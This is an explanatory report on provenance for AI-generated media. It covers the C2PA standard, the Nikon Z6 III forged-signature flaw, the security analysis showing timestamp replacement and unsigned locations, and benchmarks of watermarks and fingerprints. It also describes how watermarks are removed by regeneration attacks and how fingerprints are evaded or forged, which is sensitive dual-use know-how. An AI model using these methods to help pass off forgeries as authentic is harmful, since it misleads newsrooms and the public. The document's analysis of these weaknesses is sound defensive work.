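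Studies that start from content already in circulation have to estimate how much of it is AI-generated. Rijo (2026) describes one such study in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*. A seller of detection software, Resemble AI, examined Facebook and Instagram ad files from 509 brands and flagged about one in 11 as containing AI media. Only 2 of the 3,379 flagged files disclosed AI use. The flags come from a classifier, so some may be wrong. One in 11 implies some 37,000 files in all, and if the software wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the genuine ones, nearly 700 of its flags would be mistakes. Even with those removed, fewer than one in a thousand of the flagged files disclosed AI use. The study does not show whether the advertisers' files ever had metadata that Meta could have read.

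### RAND's objection and the supporters' answer

In June 2026 RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a commentary called "Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security". According to a summary by the marketing site Make Influence, RAND argues that C2PA succeeds only if every link from capture to display honours the standard, which it considers unrealistic in an open system where most platforms recompress uploads. RAND had given a similar warning in *The Case for and Against AI Watermarking* (2024), which argued that hype about marking AI output was hiding practical problems that had long kept watermarks from spreading in other fields, such as copyright management.

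C2PA's supporters acknowledge that records get lost. C2PA's own security document for an earlier version of the standard states that the design does not protect against the complete removal of a manifest, and refers implementers to soft bindings. Paquin (2025), who supports the standard, proposes backing it up with watermarks and fingerprints, and with AI detectors as a last line of defence. In January 2025 the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and several partner agencies recommended watermarks and fingerprints under the name Durable Content Credentials. These backups answer RAND on technical grounds, but they give the platform more to do, since somebody must look for the watermark, query a store of records and show the result.

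The other reply is that the problem is the companies' priorities. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lack only the will. Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, also thought disclosure was not the platforms' highest priority. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, concluded from the March audit that nobody could take the companies' voluntary commitments seriously. California's legal requirements for large platforms take effect in 2027.

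The March results support Quinn more than RAND on labels. A label needs only a generator that writes the record and a platform that reads it at upload. Most of the failures in the table come from software that looked in the wrong place or could not interpret a newer record, and engineers can fix that without changing how the internet handles files. RAND is right about the record itself, which a viewer could inspect and a newsroom could check, because it has to survive every later copy. Records are also rarely attached in the first place. IPTC's crawler found a manifest in only 15 of the 6,845 images it checked in mid-2026, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, though a crawler cannot tell how many of the others once had one.

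Since the March audit, several platforms have begun to rely less on the record. YouTube announced that it would label AI-generated videos automatically, whether or not their creators disclose them. In November 2026, X was testing a way to detect and tag AI posts (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). Meta has given users more responsibility for labelling. From 2 December, an AI-made image on Instagram or Facebook that someone could reasonably mistake for a photograph must carry a label, and Meta may leave it out of recommendations until it does (KBY Technologies, 2026, *Instagram AI Label Rules*).

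Meta's rule gives honest users a good reason to remember the label. To penalise a dishonest user, Meta must first recognise the picture as AI-made, possibly without any metadata. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook expands AI disclosures*, describes the penalty as a limit on reach, so an unlabelled fake that Meta detects can stay online, and people can still download and share it.

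## The Nikon Z6 III and the security analysis of C2PA: signed records that mislead

The posting tests measured how often a record disappears, but a false record that survives can do more harm. In September 2025 a photographer showed that a new function in a Nikon camera could produce false records.

### A signed picture that the camera never took

Nikon added C2PA signing to the Z6 III mirrorless camera with a firmware update on 27 August 2025. The camera was the first Nikon product to support the Nikon Authenticity Service, which was aimed mainly at media organisations and creators who need their work to be highly trustworthy. Photographers had to register with the Nikon Imaging Cloud to get a certificate for the camera. Nikon said on its Canadian site that the service was part of its commitment to protecting news organisations from AI-generated misinformation and fabricated images.

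Adam Horshack, a long-time contributor to Nikon Rumors, found that the camera would also sign a picture it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported the flaw on 4 September, eight days after the release, and noted that Nikon still regarded the function as a beta. Horshack needed only a Z6 III with a certificate installed, and did not have to steal a key or break any cryptography. His first signed picture was a photograph of a screenshot. A later one was an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image, so it had no signs of a photographed screen for a forensic examiner to find. The hash, the signature and the certificate's issuer would all have passed verification.

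Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported. This stopped new users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could still sign pictures. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), a camera lost its certificate only when its owner next connected it to the cloud service. A forger could therefore keep signing pictures by staying offline, while photographers who connected their cameras lost the function.

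Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* then reported that Nikon would revoke every certificate it had issued. Sources differ on the date. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA, dates the revocation to November 2025. But the paper, written in April 2026, also says the revocation happened more than six months earlier, which fits September better, and PetaPixel was already discussing revoked certificates on 22 September.

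heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* judged that a full solution would probably require new firmware, for which Nikon had given no timetable. By early December 2026 Nikon had announced no return of the service.

Revocation also had little practical effect. PetaPixel and heise online both found that public checking tools still accepted pictures from cameras whose certificates Nikon had revoked. The software kit that C2PA tools use contains code for checking revocation, but the standard procedure did not run it, and Nikon could not make other organisations' validators do so.

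### Five goals and a formal model

Golaszewski and Krawetz's team came from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), the forensics company Hacker Factor and the NSA. Krawetz, who runs Hacker Factor, has evaluated C2PA since 2021 and knows the standard unusually well. He also operates a photo-analysis service, which gives him a professional stake in a different way of checking pictures. The NSA had publicly described Content Credentials as a provenance solution in January 2025.

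The team examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and an early version of the conformance programme. It measured them against five security goals. C2PA claims only two of them:

- Claim integrity: a conforming validator can detect tampering with the record.
- Weak file integrity: a conforming validator can detect changes to the file, except in regions that the signer excluded from the hash.

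The team added three that it considers essential for any provenance system:

- Timestamp agreement: the signer and the validator agree on the time of signing.
- Validator consistency: conforming validators that use the same version and trust lists reach the same verdict on a record.
- Strong file integrity: a conforming validator can detect a change to any part of the file, including ordinary metadata.

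The researchers used a program called the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer to test how far signer and validator agree. Its user describes the parties to an exchange, here the program that signs the record, the time-stamping authority and the validator, and the messages they send. The analyser assumes that an attacker can intercept, withhold and replay messages but cannot break the cryptography. Starting from what one party has received, it works out every essentially different course of events that could have led there. If the validator has accepted a record and every possible course of events includes a signer who signed exactly that record, the two parties agree on it. If the signer had something different in some courses of events, an attacker may be able to bring one of them about.

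UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the notice for a talk the team gave in February, reports strong agreement between signer and validator on the record's assertions, but none on its trusted timestamp. The chain of hashes from the picture to the signature therefore works as intended.

In April, Golaszewski and colleagues concluded that C2PA achieves none of the five goals, although the February notice had credited it with making assertions tamper-evident. The conclusion rests on certificate revocation, and nobody had broken the signatures in the meantime. If a thief has a signer's key and validators do not check whether the issuer has revoked the certificate, the thief can sign anything, and all five goals fail. The claim that C2PA fails on every goal therefore owes much to this one serious fault, and claim integrity still holds for a signer whose key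 is safe.

The other findings concern particular parts of the design, and the team proposed fixes for most of them. Google adopted some of these in the Pixel 10 Pro, and C2PA adopted some in version 2.3. Version 2.4, in April 2026, addressed none of the remaining concerns.

### Revocation checks that nobody has to make

C2PA makes revocation checks optional for validators, for privacy reasons. The only method it permits is the Online Certificate Status Protocol, in which the validator queries the issuer's server about a particular certificate. The issuer then learns that somebody is checking that certificate, and when. Some phones now use a new certificate for every photograph, in which case the query in effect identifies the photograph.

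The older alternative is a certificate revocation list. The issuer publishes a list of all the certificates it has revoked, and the validator downloads the whole list and searches it locally, so the issuer does not learn which certificate the user is checking. C2PA forbids this method. The team recommends instead that every validator be required to check revocation status using a method that protects privacy. Lists can grow long, since revoking one phone that has used thousands of certificates means listing all of them, but this is a well-understood engineering problem. In version 2.3, C2PA clarified how validators should handle responses from the issuer's server but left the check optional. C2PA's security document counts the optional collection of revocation status as a benefit of the design.

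The privacy argument against revocation checks is weaker because checking a file already reveals a lot. In *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, McCollum (2026), a doctoral researcher at the University of Bristol, compares the UMBC paper with work by Jacobo Castellanos of WITNESS on the surveillance risks of C2PA. McCollum reports that the UMBC team showed that websites that check uploaded files receive the whole file, all its metadata, the user's internet address and the time of the check. Even a validator running on the user's own device contacted a server every minute while the session was open, which would reveal when an investigator was examining something and for how long. The team also found that using a new certificate for each photograph does not fully prevent linking, because details such as the version of the editing program and the order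 of edits can still connect pictures from one device. Photographers therefore still bear much of the privacy risk, while viewers lose the protection of a revocation check.

A compulsory revocation check would not have fully solved the Nikon problem. Records signed before a revocation remain valid, so a forgery with a trusted timestamp from the first days of September could still pass unless the issuer backdated the revocation to the day the service began. Backdating would also invalidate every genuine photograph that Z6 III owners had signed in those days.

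### Two validators, two verdicts

One of the team's examples is an AI image that Horshack's Nikon had signed. Long after the revocation, Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid, while Verifieddit, another conforming validator, reported it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate, so a picture editor who tried both would have had no way to tell which was right. The team found other images on which widely used tools disagreed, including about whether AI had made the picture.

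C2PA's own rules allow for much of this. C2PA requires a validator to support at least one version of the standard, and the validator may ignore any elements of a record that it does not support. C2PA sensibly wants older tools to be able to read newer files, and it asks developers to indicate when a tool has understood only part of a record. But two validators can follow these rules and give different answers, and a signer need not state which version it used. A milder form of the problem appeared in the posting tests, where Pinterest could read OpenAI's simpler records but not Google's.

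The team proposes making consistent results compulsory. It also wants independent security audits, because it found that the conformance programme sets no security requirements for validators and certifies products largely on their makers' word, without anyone examining the source code. Version 2.3 of C2PA added a field for the version number but made it optional. A signer can now also declare which trust list it used to check an earlier record.

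In February 2026, C2PA announced that the programme helps ensure that any product displaying a Content Credentials badge "handles authenticity data accurately". Inspect's result for the Nikon image is hard to reconcile with that claim.

### Dates that somebody can replace

C2PA's timestamps protect the signature, but the signature does not protect the timestamp. For a claim C with the signature S, the time-stamping authority returns a token:

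T = the authority's signature over H(S) and the time t

Neither C nor S refers to T, because both were complete before T existed. If somebody replaces T with another token for the same S but a different time, the new token also matches the signature, and a validator cannot tell which one came with the file. The team altered the timestamp of a test image in this way, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site displayed the new date without a warning.

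An honest authority always stamps the current time, so a replacement date should be later than the original. This limits the harm, but an old photograph of a fire at the city hall could still acquire a signing date from this morning. The later date could also fall after the certificate expired, and a sound record would then fail its check. The February notice stresses this kind of damage, in which an adversary uses competing timestamps to cast doubt on a genuine record.

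The team proposes placing a trusted timestamp in an assertion, inside the data that the signer signs, so that removing or changing it would break the signature. Apple's signed time tokens use a related idea. C2PA has let signers include a "claimed" signing time since version 2.2, but that is only the signer's own statement and depends on the signer's clock. The changes that C2PA lists for version 2.3 include no fix for trusted timestamps.

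### A location outside the signature

C2PA lets signers exclude parts of a file from the hash, and the Pixel 10 Pro excludes the GPS location. The researchers took a photograph with the phone and changed its location. Proofmode Verify, a conforming validator, did not detect the change and displayed the false location. Someone could use the same method to make a genuine picture of a burning building appear to come from another city while keeping its signature valid.

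*How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) advertises the top assurance level for Google's camera app, but that level does not apply to data outside the signature. The first Pixel 10 software left even more of the ordinary camera metadata unsigned, although the UMBC team judged it compliant with the specification.

C2PA supports these exclusions partly for privacy, so that a photographer can delete the location later without invalidating the record. The team would rather have the camera sign the whole file and require an additional signature for any later deletion. C2PA's redaction rules already provide part of what this would need. But C2PA has moved towards more exclusions, and version 2.3 added them to a second method of hashing files to allow more flexibility.

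If the signature protected all the metadata, newsrooms would break the record whenever they added a caption with ordinary software. Validators could prevent much of the deception more simply by marking any location or caption outside the signature as unsigned, or by not showing it beside signed data.

### Records that fail with age

The Arizona Secretary of State, whose office oversees the state's elections, ran a pilot programme with Content Credentials. One of the pilot's images passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later on both the Verify site and Adobe's Inspect, although nobody had changed the file. McCollum, who read the full analysis, reports more generally that signed content can stop validating within a year.

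American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, and sets retention periods of about two years for some financial records and political advertisements. According to C2PA's specification, the record of a photograph "would remain valid indefinitely", but this depends on a trusted timestamp, which signers may omit. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. In Arizona's case, C2PA's move away from its interim trust list may also have contributed.

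None of the team's six main recommendations deals directly with expiry. Its call for securely bound timestamps would help only if signers also had to include them. Under the existing rules, an archive can protect itself by adding a timestamp to each file before the certificate expires, but somebody has to know about the deadline and do the work. McCollum notes that records that stop validating also make it harder to build a reliable long-term profile of a photographer, which might please privacy advocates. This protection is weak, because anyone can still read the data in an expired record.

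### C2PA's silence, and the faults it could repair

C2PA, Adobe and Google do not seem to have published answers to the analysis. The C2PA news page listed nothing about it between April and the end of July 2026, although it did announce a new implementation guide. C2PA's statement that version 2.3 brought "stronger security" dates from February, before the paper came out. Google and C2PA did accept some of the paper's suggestions in the products and the specification, which makes it difficult to dismiss the criticism as mistaken. It is unclear why C2PA did not accept the others.

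Most of the faults lie in this specification, not in signed provenance itself. C2PA chose to make revocation checks, version numbers and timestamps optional, and to allow timestamps to be replaced. It could reverse all of these choices with existing techniques. I would make revocation checks mandatory first, because without them the system cannot recover when a product turns out to be insecure.

Excluding captions and locations is a harder case, because any system must either protect the whole file or let people edit it with ordinary tools.

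The Nikon flaw reflects a weakness in every system of signed records, because they all rely on devices to sign only what they should. The error was in one manufacturer's software, and no wording in C2PA's standard could have prevented it. Better hardware, such as Apple's signing sensor, can make such errors rarer, but manufacturers will still make mistakes. Each time they recall signing certificates, they will have to choose between leaving some forgeries valid and discrediting genuine photographs from the same cameras.

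Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. The advice is sound where a valid record would settle the matter, as it might in court. It is too broad for newsrooms whose picture desks treat the record as a lead and still check with other sources, such as the fire brigade. Of the four illustrated examples in the team's summary, three are demonstrations and one is an accidental failure in Arizona. None shows anyone using these faults to deceive the public. Forgers have had little reason to try because so few people see the records, but that would change if platforms displayed them widely.

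None of these repairs would make the signed statements true or complete, a limit that *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) also emphasises. Manufacturers can reduce the problem by having the camera measure more of the scene. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* addresses the objection that a camera will sign a photograph of a monitor by including a depth check, intended to distinguish a three-dimensional subject from a flat image on a screen. As of December 2026 the service covers only still photographs. A depth check also cannot detect a staged scene, because the objects in front of the camera are real and only the story about them is false.

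## Watermarks and fingerprints used to recover a lost record

Repairs to the signed record help only while the file still has one, and most platforms delete it on upload. The durable Content Credentials that the NSA recommended are meant for files that have lost their record. The signer keeps a second copy of the record online and links the picture to it with a watermark, a fingerprint or both, which software can later use to find the copy. C2PA calls these links soft bindings.

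In *Durable Content Credentials*, the Content Authenticity Initiative acknowledges that metadata, watermarks and fingerprints are each too weak alone. But it expects the combination to keep provenance available "no matter where a piece of content goes", a claim that researchers can test.

### From a stripped picture back to its manifest

Suppose the company whose generator made the picture of smoke over the city hall had adopted the proposal. Its software would first hide a watermark in the picture. The watermark would contain a short identifier and a pointer to the online store where the manifest would be kept. The software would then compute a fingerprint of the watermarked picture, write the identifier and fingerprint into the manifest, and sign the manifest. Finally, it would embed the manifest in the file and put a copy in the store.

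The picture reaches the newspaper through a group chat, without its manifest. The editor's software can then look for the copy:

1. It runs a watermark detector on the picture and reads the identifier.
2. It sends the identifier to the store, which returns the manifest registered under it.
3. It computes a fingerprint of the picture and compares it with the one in the manifest.
4. It checks the manifest's signature and certificate, as it would have done if the manifest had still been in the file.

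If the detector finds no watermark, the software can search the store by fingerprint instead. Comparing fingerprints also protects against a watermark copied from another picture. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials*, the signature covers the fingerprint in the manifest, so a forger who copies the watermark cannot change the fingerprint to match the new picture.

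The signature check shows that the manifest is genuine, but not that it belongs to this exact file. The group chat has probably compressed the picture again, so the hard binding no longer matches. The manifest is linked to the file by the watermark and the fingerprint, which are designed to tolerate changes, and C2PA's specification forbids using soft bindings like these in place of a hard one. The editor now knows where the picture probably came from, but still has to find out whether somebody altered it on the way.

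Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* documents a working service of this kind. A program reads the identifier that Adobe's open-source watermark, TrustMark, has hidden in a picture. It sends the identifier and the picture to Adobe's cloud, receives the ID of any matching manifest, and downloads that manifest. Other companies use different watermarks and detectors. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) reports that C2PA's list of recognised soft-binding methods had 53 entries in September 2026, 44 of them watermarks. An editor cannot reasonably try 44 detectors on every picture. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials* describes one solution, a "signposting" watermark that anyone's software can read and that identifies which company's detector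 to load. Adobe and Digimarc, a watermarking company, have tested it in browser extensions.

C2PA has also considered attacks on these links. In one, an attacker replaces the manifest in a journalist's photograph with a false one but leaves her watermark in place. A reader's software can use the watermark to fetch the original manifest and compare the two. In a harder case, the attacker strips the manifest from her audio recording, makes the watermark unreadable, embeds a new one and registers a false manifest under it. A look-up then returns the false manifest. C2PA expects the listener to notice that the attacker signed it instead of the journalist, but this is weak protection because most listeners would not know who should have signed. Microsoft's researchers have proposed stricter rules for when to act on a recovered manifest.

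Storing manifests online also puts privacy at risk. The Content Authenticity Initiative accepts that some photojournalists may not want any information about their pictures stored on a server. The documentary film-maker in WITNESS's example could protect herself by stripping the metadata from her footage, but that would not be enough if her software had also added a watermark that led to a stored manifest. Even a fingerprint can reveal something about an image. Kazempourradi and colleagues trained a program to rebuild thumbnails from learned fingerprints alone, and the results were recognisable in colour and layout. They advise services to keep raw fingerprints on their own servers and publish only values scrambled with a secret key.

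### How a learned watermark works

Early watermarking methods altered images according to rules written by engineers. Most recent methods use two neural networks trained together, an encoder that adds the mark and a decoder that looks for it. Google's SynthID-Image is the best-documented example in wide use. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) report in *SynthID-Image* that Google had by then used the system to mark more than ten billion images and video frames. OpenAI now uses SynthID too, so images from competing companies carry the same type of mark.

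During training, the encoder slightly changes an image. The program then alters the result as an ordinary user might, for example by compressing, cropping or brightening it, and passes it to the decoder. It also gives the decoder images without a mark. If f is the encoder, g the decoder, x an image and τ a randomly chosen alteration, training looks for the f and g that minimise the average of

loss(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + loss(g(τ(x)), unmarked)

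while keeping d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

The first loss is high when the decoder misses a mark in an altered image, and the second is high when it reports a mark that isn't there. The function d measures how different the marked image looks from the original, and ε is the largest difference the developers will accept. A larger ε makes the mark easier to find but also easier to see. Google found that no automatic measure of visible difference was good enough, and relied on people to judge whether they could see the marks.

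After training, the developers use held-out images to set the score at which the decoder reports a mark. The decoder can also abstain when the score is unclear. Reading an identifier is harder than detecting a mark because the decoder has to recover every bit, and Google trains the system for the two tasks separately.

SynthID-Image adds its watermark to a finished picture. Other schemes build the watermark into the generation process, which can avoid any loss of quality but ties the detector to a particular generator. Google chose to add the mark afterwards because it wanted a single scheme for all its present and future models. This also means that whoever runs the generator can skip the watermarking step.

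Google ran the published tests on SynthID-O, a version that it offers to partners. It applied 30 common types of alteration to 10,000 photographs and set each detector to wrongly flag about 0.1 per cent of unmarked images. SynthID-O found 99.98 per cent of the marked images, compared with about 91 per cent for the best openly available competitor and about 79 per cent for a version of TrustMark. With every alteration at its most severe, SynthID-O still found 99.7 per cent. The results are excellent, but Google chose the alterations that it had designed the system to withstand, and the competing methods had been trained on other sets of alterations. On a large platform, a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would produce 100,000 false reports among 100 million unmarked uploads.

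### An independent test of the openly available methods

Kazempourradi and colleagues published the most useful comparison in October 2026. They work for Original Pictures Technologies, a company that develops provenance software but made none of the methods tested. They included only methods that anyone can download, which excludes SynthID. They applied 12 watermarking methods, in 39 configurations, to 85 images, 46 audio clips and six short videos, then put the marked files through 32 routine changes, such as compression and resizing.

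PixelSeal, a watermark from Meta's researchers, had the best overall balance of invisibility, robustness and speed for images. After ordinary JPEG compression, 98.8 per cent of its bits were correct, but because it has no error correction, all 256 bits of its identifier were correct in only 31.8 per cent of images. Software checking for a known identifier can accept a near match, but an editor looking up an unknown one needs the whole identifier. TrustMark, which corrects errors, recovered the whole identifier from every compressed image at its default strength.

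Cropping did more harm than compression. When the testers kept only the middle half of an image's width and height, TrustMark's decoder did no better than guessing. The Watermark Anything Model, which is designed to work on small areas, still kept 96.4 per cent of its bits.

The fingerprint tests covered 35 methods, 21 of them for images. The testers built a registry of 98,985 product photographs from Amazon listings, altered 2,000 of them in 35 ways each, and searched for the originals. They also searched with pictures that were not in the registry to measure how often each method returned a false match. They then set the threshold so that an unregistered picture would match a given registered picture with a probability of one in ten million.

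At that threshold, the best method found the original for 75.5 per cent of the altered images, but its training data is licensed only for non-commercial use, which rules it out for many services. The best method without that restriction, a general-purpose image model called DINOv2, found 65.0 per cent. PDQ, a simpler fingerprint from Meta that companies already use to share lists of known harmful images, found 49.5 per cent. The ISCC code, the only open standard among the fingerprints on C2PA's list, found 42.7 per cent. The simple fingerprints handled compression and resizing almost perfectly but failed on geometric changes such as cropping. When the edges were cropped to leave 70 per cent of each side, PDQ never ranked the original first, whereas the smaller version of DINOv2 did so for 91 per cent of the images.

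A fingerprint can match an altered picture to its original without revealing the alteration. In a separate test, the researchers changed a patch of each picture, for instance by pasting in part of another photograph. When the patch covered only 1 per cent of the picture, a leading learned fingerprint still matched 99 per cent of the copies to their originals. A changed face or street sign can be that small. Software can line up the copy with the original and mark the differences, which worked well for replaced text and less well when an AI model had filled in the patch. For this, the store would have to keep the original picture as well as the manifest.

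### What the two methods cover together

The proposal assumes that watermarks and fingerprints fail on different copies. To check this, the researchers watermarked the registered items, altered the marked copies, and counted how many each method could still trace. The table shows the results for one pair of freely usable methods in each medium.

| Medium | Watermark | Fingerprint | At least one of them |
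|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| Audio | 24% | 67% | 71% |
| Video | 92% | 62% | 92% |

For images, the two methods together covered 69 per cent of the copies. If their failures had been independent, they would have missed only 0.38 × 0.39 of the copies, about 15 per cent, and covered 85 per cent, but the two methods often miss the same copies. Neither handled large crops, rotations of 15 degrees or more, or pictures placed inside screenshots. Using the best fingerprint, which has non-commercial training data, raised the combined share to 78 per cent.

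The screenshot result matters for the newsroom because the Content Authenticity Initiative presents survival of screenshots as the main strength of a watermark. The test placed each picture inside a larger image of a screen, as when someone captures a whole post, so an editor who cropped the picture out first might get better results. The percentages do not predict results on a real platform, because the tests counted every alteration equally and severe ones are rarer in practice than compression. The video figure is also somewhat flattering, because the software checked each clip against the identifier it was supposed to have, which is easier than identifying an unknown clip among all the registered ones.

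The two methods can interfere with each other. Adding the watermark changed the ISCC code of 62 per cent of images so much that they no longer matched their unmarked originals. With PDQ, this happened to only 0.3 per cent. A service that uses both methods must therefore compute the fingerprint after adding the watermark, the order that the Content Authenticity Initiative describes.

### False matches in a large registry

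A missed match leaves the editor with no information, but a false match attaches somebody else's history to the picture. How often this happens depends on the size of the registry. If p is the probability that an unregistered picture matches any one entry, and N is the number of entries, the expected number of false matches per search is N × p. At the benchmark's rate of one in ten million:

- a registry of 100,000 pictures gives 100,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.01 false matches per search, or one in every hundred searches;
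- a registry of 100 million pictures gives 10 false matches per search.

A fingerprint that performs well in the benchmark would therefore be close to useless on its own for a large AI company. If Google registered ten billion images, each search would return about 1,000 wrong candidates. Stricter thresholds help, but with ten million entries, the probability of a false match per comparison would have to fall to one in a billion to keep false matches to one search in a hundred. The benchmark had too few test pictures to measure a rate that low. Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting the registry instead, for example by keeping fingerprints only for a limited period, after which the system could no longer match those pictures.

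Near-copies also make records harder to recover. Amazon's sellers reuse designs, so the registry contained the same artwork on cases for different phone models. When the researchers counted these variants as separate items, no image method found more than 24 per cent of the altered pictures at the strict threshold, because a threshold that excluded the near-copies also excluded most genuine matches. A second check that compared the pictures' details did not solve this, since near-copies share those details. A picture agency that registers several versions of each photograph would have a similar problem unless it grouped them under one entry.

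Watermarks produce false matches for a different reason. When the researchers tested unmarked images, each untouched and in three altered versions, TrustMark's decoder reported an identifier in 5.9 to 15.3 per cent of the images, depending on the variant. The error correction that helps TrustMark recover identifiers causes these false matches. It replaces the bits the decoder reads with the nearest valid code, and some unmarked images happen to give bits close to a valid code. Adobe's look-up service uses the variant with the lowest rate, with a different error-correction setting.

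Software can avoid most of these mistakes by never treating a decoded identifier as proof in itself. When the expected identifier is known, the software can require at least 74 of the 100 transmitted bits to agree, and no unmarked image in the benchmark passed that test. Theory predicts that fewer than one unmarked image in a million would pass, but the benchmark's 85 images were too few to confirm this. An editor with an unknown picture has no expected identifier, so the software has to look up the decoded one and discard it if it isn't registered. TrustMark's identifiers have 61 bits in the tested setting. If false identifiers were spread evenly across all possible values, only about one in 23 billion would match an entry in a registry of 100 million. A long watermark therefore suits large registries much better than a fingerprint does.

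Short watermarks do not have this advantage. AudioSeal, the best audio watermark in the benchmark, holds 16 bits, which allows 65,536 identifiers. In a registry of 100 million recordings, about 1,500 would share each identifier.

### Removing a watermark on purpose

All of these tests imitate the changes a picture undergoes as people share it. Someone trying to remove a watermark can instead choose the alteration that harms the mark most and the picture least. Zhao and colleagues proved in 2024 that invisible marks made of small pixel changes can always be removed this way. Their "regeneration" attack adds random noise to the marked picture, then has a generative model reconstruct a clean one. Because the mark is designed to be faint, enough noise obscures it so thoroughly that the model cannot restore it. The attacker needs only the marked picture, but adding more noise may make the reconstruction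 differ more from the original.

In the same year, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted a competition in which teams tried to remove watermarks without damaging the images. The winners removed nearly all the watermarks. After the proof and the competition, it was no longer reasonable to expect an invisible watermark to withstand every attacker.

In Google's response, published in 2025, Gowal and colleagues call perfect security impossible and aim instead to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. Their system should resist an attacker who has limited computing power and can only submit pictures to Google's service. They tested it against weaker, off-the-shelf regeneration models, but published detection rates only for ordinary alterations. They say attacks become much easier for anyone who has the same picture with and without the mark. Google can prevent that more easily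 in its own products than when it supplies the watermark to other companies, so wider use of SynthID may have made it more exposed. Google can update its decoder at any time, but a picture keeps the mark it received when it was generated, so later improvements to the mark cannot protect published pictures.

Research from 2026 has not changed this assessment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, survey five kinds of protective signals in images, including provenance marks. They found that researchers had tested most protections only against opponents who did not adapt, and that claims of protection most often fail against opponents who know the method.

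An attacker can defeat a fingerprint by altering the picture until its fingerprint changes, even though there is no added mark to remove. Kazempourradi and colleagues tried this on 100 registered images for each setting. With full knowledge of the method, they evaded every learned fingerprint on every image, using changes too small to see. PDQ withstood the smallest changes for 78 per cent of the images, but for only 3 per cent when they allowed changes four times as large. Simple edits were enough against audio and video fingerprints, as slight changes of pitch or speed defeated the audio methods and slight cropping defeated most of the video ones.

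### Forging a match, and generators without a mark

A forger might copy an AI company's watermark onto a genuine photograph of a fire so that a detector reports it as AI-made. Software that also looks up the watermark's manifest and compares fingerprints will find that the registered picture shows something else. A detector that only reports whether a mark is present cannot make this check. Google tries to make copied marks fail by training the encoder to fit each mark to its own picture, and Gowal and colleagues suggest accepting a mark only if the picture also matches a stored fingerprint.

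A forger can also attack the fingerprint. In the benchmark's tests, the researchers altered unrelated pictures to make them match a chosen registered one. The fingerprint that was best at finding altered copies was also the easiest to fool. Slight changes made 87 per cent of the unrelated pictures match their targets, and somewhat larger ones succeeded every time. PDQ, which is much worse at finding cropped copies, accepted only 6 per cent, even after changes that visibly damaged the picture. A service could search with a learned fingerprint and confirm the result with a simpler one, though the benchmark did not test that combination. A person comparing the two pictures would notice at once that they show different things, but would find it much harder to spot a small change to the same picture.

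Many forgers do not need any of these attacks because they can run a generator that adds no watermark. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) also acknowledge this gap in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*. The developer of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, can train the generator itself to produce watermarked pictures, but someone who has the files can still retrain it or replace the part that adds the watermark.

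### Whether a removable mark is still worth having

Defenders of watermarks reply that they can be useful even if they can be removed. Susser and colleagues require only "some amount of friction" against removal, and Gowal and colleagues similarly aim to make attacks resource-intensive. The argument is convincing for accidental loss and casual deception. Most people who forward the picture of the smoke would never think of running a regeneration attack on it, and a teenager who makes a fake for a joke may not bother. A well-funded influence campaign will remove the watermark or use a generator that doesn't add one. The friction also disappears once somebody puts an effective attack into a free app that anyone can use easily. None of these researchers measured how often people try to remove watermarks, so nobody can reliably quantify the benefit.

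Susser and colleagues suggest that a platform could check a random sample of uploads for watermarks to estimate how much of its content comes from the generators that add them. This use suits an imperfect signal better. They compare it to testing waste water for a disease, which shows how far an infection has spread without diagnosing anyone.

Errors in detection matter much less here, because the platform can correct for them. If a detector reports marks in a share r of the sample, finds a share t of the marked items and wrongly flags a share f of the unmarked ones, the real share of marked items is (r − f) ÷ (t − f). For example, if the detector flags 10 per cent of uploads, with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, about 11 per cent of uploads carry a mark. The platform could get realistic values for t and f by posting its own marked and unmarked test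 items. The result would be a minimum for all AI-made content, since it leaves out content from generators that add no watermark and pictures whose marks somebody has deliberately removed.

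## TrueMedia and the evidence on combining several classifiers

When a picture has no provenance record, watermark or registered fingerprint, only classifiers are left. A single classifier's result is weak evidence, so some services run several classifiers, known as an ensemble, and combine their results. TrueMedia.org, a Seattle non-profit, offered a free ensemble during the 2024 elections, and the material it collected became a test set for individual classifiers.

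### From a suspicious post to a verdict

Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and former head of the Allen Institute for AI, founded TrueMedia with money from Garrett Camp, a co-founder of Uber. Aerin Kim, who led the machine-learning team, says in *From Deepfake Detection to AI Video Generation* that the engineers started in December 2023 and had a first version within three months. Journalists and fact-checkers got access in April 2024. TrueMedia opened the service to everyone in September, and its announcement, *TrueMedia.org Makes Deepfake Detection Tool Freely Available to Public* (2024), called the offer revolutionary.

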